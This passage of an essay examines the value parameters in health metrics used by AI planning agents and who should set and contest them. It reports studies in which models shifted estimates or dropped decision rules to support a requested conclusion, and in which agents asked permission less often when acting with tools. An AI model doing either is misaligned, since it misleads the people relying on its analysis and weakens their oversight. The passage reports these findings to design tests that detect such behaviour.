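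*DelegationBench* (2026) uses pairs of cases that differ in one important feature to test whether agents ask permission before actions such as permanently deleting a file. A simple keyword rule agreed with human judges more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs. Every model also asked the user less often when acting with tools than when only judging a proposed action. A test of whether agents warn users that a contested value has decided a plan should therefore let the agent spend a budget, at least in simulation, instead of asking what it would do. *DelegationBench* covers only permission, and whether agents give this warning remains untested.

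The best evidence on whether models choose constants to suit a conclusion comes from data analysis. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models simulated prices from before and after hospital mergers. They asked the models to determine whether prices rose, to show that they rose, or to show that they did not. The models that were most accurate when asked neutrally, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, often shifted their estimates most when asked to show no rise. A model could read a request to show something as a request for advocacy, but Allen and Peterson reply that an advocate can present estimates favourably without changing them. They could also compare each estimate with a true effect built into the data. A discount rate has no true value, so someone testing the planning agent can only check whether the rate changes with the request.

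Tests need to check an agent's decision rule as well as its numbers. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), two agents each analysed the same survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces support for social policy. When the agents were prompted to look for supporting results, the share of Claude Code's reports that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code had left out the rule for deciding when the evidence counted as support. A planning agent could likewise calculate every score correctly and then switch its criterion from total QALYs to deaths prevented.

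Requiring the agent to record its constants and its rule before it sees any scores would make it harder to choose them to favour a particular programme. Testers also have an advantage over people who review human analysts, because an agent's selection of an analysis can be replayed if the model, tools and settings stay fixed, as *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out. A tester could swap the figures for A and C, run the agent again, and see whether the discount rate changes to suit the programme the agent seemed to favour.

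### Where registers and tests fall short

A complete register soon becomes too long to read, since ten parameters with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. A spreadsheet can calculate them all, but the malaria simulation took days for a single policy, so someone must decide which combinations to run. A practical report would list the few choices that change the decision and keep the full register for anyone who wants to check it.

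A long list can also create false balance. A comes first in eight of the eleven changed versions in the first table, but this isn't evidence for A, since many of those versions were included precisely because they change the order. A range should also exclude mistakes, such as the malaria formula that values a newborn's life less when life expectancy rises. Nobody needs to weigh that formula against standard discounting. The reason recorded in step 3 helps identify what to exclude, since a setting that nobody can defend doesn't belong in the range. But a designer can abuse this rule by calling an inconvenient view indefensible and narrowing the range until the decision looks secure.

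Tests of agents also contain value parameters. The rubric in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) deducts 8 points from an assistant that makes an important decision for the user or strongly pushes one option, and 2 points if it fails to mention that the decision is important. People who want a clear recommendation would choose different deductions. The warning check has the same bias, since it is based on the assumption that a contested choice is worth interrupting a person for.

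A test still contains value choices when careful experts write its rubrics. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined *MoReBench* and found that 44% of its rubrics broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average, which is enough to change a verdict about whether models reason well. Models asked to write rubrics themselves also listed many considerations that the experts had left out, though a longer list isn't necessarily better, and another AI model helped judge which considerations were missing.

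One safeguard is to check whether a rubric favours a conclusion. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) tells its AI judge to consider whether it would give the same score to equally good reasoning for a different moral position. Testing this is safer than relying on the judge's answer. For *MoReBench*, experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the average scores were almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55. A tester of the planning agent could write three equally open reports, each recommending a different programme, and correct the rubric if their scores differed.

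## Deciding who sets the values and how others can challenge them

Someone still has to make the value choices in an objective after they have been listed. An official who learns that A ranks above C if a full life is assumed to be longer than 85 years still has to decide what length to assume. In practice, economists, survey teams and programmers have made most of these choices. Ministers raised England's price per QALY as part of a trade deal.

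### How many values to build in

Schroeder, in *Which Values Should Be Built Into Economic Measures?*, distinguishes three attitudes among economists. One group, the maximalists, would build in every value that bears on the decision. On their view, if a health minister ought to care more about a teenager's death than a baby's, the analyst should weight the QALYs that way before the minister sees them. Alan Williams's case for putting numbers on ethical principles supports this view. But the minister, not the analyst, should judge whose death matters more, and a minister who disagrees with the weights may have no way to remove them.

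Minimalists would keep value judgments out of metrics wherever they can. Nobody leaves smokers out of lung cancer statistics on the ground that their illness matters less, and minimalists see no better reason to adjust QALYs. But leaving a value judgment out of a metric doesn't always allow someone else to make it later. If an economist counts only the years that victims would actually have lived, a minister who thinks this unfair to places where people die young usually can't correct for it.

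Murray took a middle position in 1996. He would build in values that many people hold after reflection and that good reasons support. Schroeder also prefers a middle position, but thinks Murray's test leaves out whether users can change the value afterwards. He calls a choice "user-assessable" if users can change it and "fixed" if they realistically can't.

A ministry that receives unweighted DALYs broken down by age can apply its own age weights in a spreadsheet. It cannot change the assumed life expectancy without data on deaths by age, sex and place, plus a life table for each place. In 2004, Trude Arnesen and Lydia Kapiriri recalculated results from the Global Burden of Disease study with different age weights and discount rates, but had to give up on varying life expectancy because they lacked the underlying data.

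Schroeder concludes that economists have strong reason to take a position on values that users cannot adjust, even when they are unsure which position is right. On values that users can adjust, economists often have reason to stay neutral. Whether users can adjust a value depends on what analysts publish. Users can easily add age weights to unweighted figures, but they could not remove them from a single total, such as the 28 million years of life lost to malaria.

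Schroeder raises two objections to having economists publish several versions and letting users choose. DALYs contain more than a dozen value choices, so no publication could cover all the combinations, and most readers will use the headline figure anyway. Cheap computing has weakened the first objection, since an AI agent with the raw data could produce any version on request. The second still holds, because most people will accept whatever default the agent starts with.

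A total doesn't show who gained, so a user who wants to favour the worse off can't adjust it without data on individuals. Schroeder therefore recommends that economists build some priority for the worse off into QALYs and DALYs and present that version as the main result, with the unweighted one beside it. A working group that included the public could choose the formula. A World Health Organization group of philosophers, economists and clinicians agreed on priority for people with less lifetime health, which is some evidence that such groups can reach agreement.

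Different ways of favouring the worse off conflict with each other. NICE's severity weights would give priority to Ann, who is 70, while a rule based on lifetime health would give priority to Ben, who has been ill since birth. Someone who cares mainly about present severity might prefer no weighting to the World Health Organization's weighting. Schroeder's proposal works only if most people find the chosen formula closer to their own view than the simple sum, and one group's agreement doesn't show that they do.

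### Developer, institution and user

Whether a value is fixed in an AI system depends on how the developer built it. An agent that scores programmes in a spreadsheet can recalculate with a new discount rate in a second. The blood pressure planner learned its treatment rules from a reward that already contained the 0.97, so a clinic that wanted another rate would have to retrain it. The malaria agents fall in between. If officials had a record of deaths by age in each of the 512 simulations, they could rescore them all with a better life table, but the agents would still have used those simulations to search for policies that suited the old one.

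The person who can change a parameter may not be the right person to change it. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, a recommendation system does what its developer wants by maximizing engagement on a social network. The developer discovers that the system is increasing political polarization, but carries on.

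A health metric can produce the same split. Suppose a hospital's agent maximizes the QALYs of the hospital's own patients and finds that sending people home early frees beds. The next patients gain 100 QALYs a year, while the relatives who take over the nursing lose 120. The agent has served the hospital well, but society has a net loss of 20 QALYs a year.

This suggests, as a rough rule, that people can set a value alone if they bear the consequences but need wider authority if others do.

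| Who decides | What they should set | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Values that nobody can change after training; safeguards, such as never counting added years of life as a loss | Later users can't repair these |
| Deploying institution | Discount rate, quality weights, priority for severe illness, price of a QALY, whose welfare counts | These decide between patients, who should face the same rules whichever official handles their case |
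| User | In their own treatment, the burden of taking pills and the balance between a longer and a better life | The user lives with the result |

An official who allocates money is a user in the everyday sense, but belongs in the second row. The developer should also keep the first row short by recording outcomes by age and group. Otherwise, one company's choice could spread to hundreds of hospitals.

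The institution's powers are the easiest to abuse. An insurer that sets its own price per QALY saves money by setting it low. Korinek and Balwit look to laws, markets, social norms and technical design to handle such conflicts. In England, the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) announced a limited power for ministers to direct NICE on its standard cost-effectiveness threshold. Ministers answer to Parliament for such decisions, but they also have motives unrelated to health.

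Korinek and Balwit accept that perfect social alignment is unattainable, and would settle for a partial ordering of society's preferences. Most people would probably rank A above C if A prevented 40 deaths. If it prevented ten, they would disagree, so the institution would need a way to find out what they think.

### Asking the public

One small, well-documented trial of public input involved kidney exchanges. In an exchange, patients with a willing but incompatible donor swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants. When several sets tie, technical details of the software can determine who gets a kidney.

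Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, let members of the public break those ties instead. They first asked 100 people which characteristics a policy for allocating kidneys ought and ought not to consider. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, though the question had given age as an example. Behaviour such as drinking had 53 and 5, and general health had 44 and 9. Another 289 people, the same ones whose answers researchers later compared with language models', chose between eight imaginary patients two at a time. A standard model turned these choices into a score p for each patient:

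P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other serious illness scored 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, and a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003. Freedman and colleagues used these scores only to break ties, never in a way that reduced the number of transplants. They rightly refuse to treat the scores as exchange rates, since nobody had been asked to weigh one patient against two. As exchange rates, the scores would make the first patient worth about four of the second and more than 300 of the third.

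Breaking ties still affected who was matched. In five-year simulations, the algorithm matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones, while the share matched overall stayed at about 62%. Replacing the scores with almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, made very little difference. A tie-breaker therefore requires only a ranking from the public, but an objective that adds up benefits also requires the size of each weight, which this kind of survey doesn't supply. Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and would want patients, donors and surgeons involved before anyone used it.

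Later studies raise doubts about the answers themselves. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeatedly asked 30 people about the same kidney cases, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, then did the same with another 82 people using different patient characteristics. When nearly everyone agreed about a case, individuals hardly ever changed their answers. In cases that divided people, they departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Accidental selections don't explain this, because participants in the larger study were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Such changes may cancel out in a big survey, though Boerstler and colleagues didn't test whether the totals changed. They are a more serious problem for a system that learns from one doctor or one patient.

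*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeats six kidney cases twice in every session, which can help distinguish indecision from a change of mind. Someone who answers the same case differently within a session is probably undecided, whereas someone who switches between sessions and then keeps the new answer may have changed their mind. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 people about kidney cases. Four changed their opinions as they talked, and six lacked confidence in their judgments. Seventeen wanted any use of AI in these decisions to be cautious, most with substantial human oversight.

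A one-time survey records the opinions people hold before they have discussed the question. Members of a deliberative panel hear evidence and argue before they answer, so they have time to revise their opinions. But panels are small, and the organizers choose the evidence, so people who weren't on the panel may not accept its conclusions. A sensible designer would use a panel to work out what to ask and a large survey to find out how opinion divides.

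Surveys that force people to choose can hide indecision. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) describes a hypothetical vote in which four people choose X, five choose Y and seven are undecided. Y leads, but if the survey made everyone choose and five of the seven picked X, X would win nine to seven. The paper concludes that indecision is not random choice, so a designer can't assume that undecided people will split evenly.

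Averaging hides disagreement too. Suppose half the public thinks a severely ill patient's QALY should count once, and the other half thinks it should count 2.4 times. The mean is 1.7, which is NICE's highest severity weight, but neither group chose it. Using that weight for programme A puts it far ahead of C, although half the public would fund C. Publishing the spread of answers along with the mean would at least show the people who would fund C that the result went against their view.

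A clear public majority doesn't settle what an AI system should do. Most people would give a donated kidney to a patient who hadn't damaged their own health over one who had, but the language models that Hosseini and colleagues tested mostly chose to draw lots. Someone has to decide whether the models' choice is a defect or is better than the public's.

### What people can challenge afterwards

The survey behind England's new quality weights is a good model of open procedure, up to a point. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) published the study's plan in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, with a table that listed the criticisms of England's previous attempt and replied to each. Where they had changed nothing, they explained why. For example, critics had said that nobody had justified the earlier sample size. The new team raised it to 1,200 and admitted that this figure didn't come from a formal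 calculation either.

A steering group of academics and officials oversaw the work. Its members included people from NICE and from EuroQol, which owns the questionnaire. A separate quality control team, with nobody from the study team or the steering group, reviewed the plan and the data and checked whether the modelling was reproducible. Patients and members of the public commented on the design and the interpretation. Researchers can ask EuroQol for the data, which is important because the individual answers let them change choices that are fixed in the published formula. Manski and Mullahy, for example, needed the individual answers to compare medians with means.

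The earlier English study had been less open. According to OHE's *NICE and EuroQol Research Foundation to Support New EQ-5D-5L Valuation Study*, the study's advisory group recommended reporting only one value set, to avoid "gaming". A single set stops companies from picking the version that most favours their product, but it also hides how much the weights depend on the model. Outsiders who re-analysed the data found the problems anyway, and after four independent experts had also reported on the study, NICE declined to use the weights. Independent re-analysis can therefore keep a metric from being used, if the decision-maker is willing to consider the findings.

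The second time, NICE had closed most of the large questions before the public could comment. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set* (2025), which defined the scope of the change, ruled out further quality checks apart from the journal's peer review. It called the recalculation of past appraisals "an educational exercise" that would not influence whether NICE adopted the weights. From 15 April to 13 May 2026, NICE consulted on how to implement the weights, but it did not invite comments on the content of the valuation paper or the impact studies. It also did not reopen the older decision to ask people about their own health instead of about fair priorities.

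The recalculation was the best evidence of who would lose, but NICE had decided in advance that it wouldn't count. There is a case for closing questions, since the dispute over the previous set had kept weights from the 1990s in use for years. In the same document, NICE also ruled out a review of the price per QALY. The government announced a rise in that price within about three months, so ministers could still change a parameter that patients and companies couldn't challenge in the consultation.

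Equality law gave objectors one way to challenge the change, because NICE asked whether it might discriminate unlawfully. In preparation, NICE had reviewed 214 recent appraisals and found 39 of the kind most likely to lose out. Legal objections are useful because people can make them without accepting the metric. However, British law permits indirect discrimination that an organization can justify, so an objection may only force the organization to give its reasons.

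Re-analysis takes money and expertise. Lamb describes the one that the drug industry's association did for the consultation, but few patient groups could do the same. If an AI system makes the decision, patient groups would need the objective, its settings, a way to rerun it and information about how close the decision was. Dickerson and colleagues warn that a model that keeps returning one dominant answer can make that answer look authoritative even when reasonable people disagree, which makes it harder to contest.

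An appeal works only if the person hearing it can change whatever went wrong. Suppose an agent funds C, and the parents of a child whom A would have saved appeal. If the agent missed an eleventh death that A would prevent, a reviewer can rerun the figures and reverse the decision. But if the parents object that the agent gives no priority to people who have had very little life, a reviewer who may only check whether the agent followed its objective must reject the appeal.

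The parents need a way to get their complaint to whoever sets the objective. In the summer of 2026, NICE let stakeholders propose changes to its methods through an online form. A successful proposal would probably still come too late for the parents, because NICE applies new methods only to evaluations that start after it publishes them.
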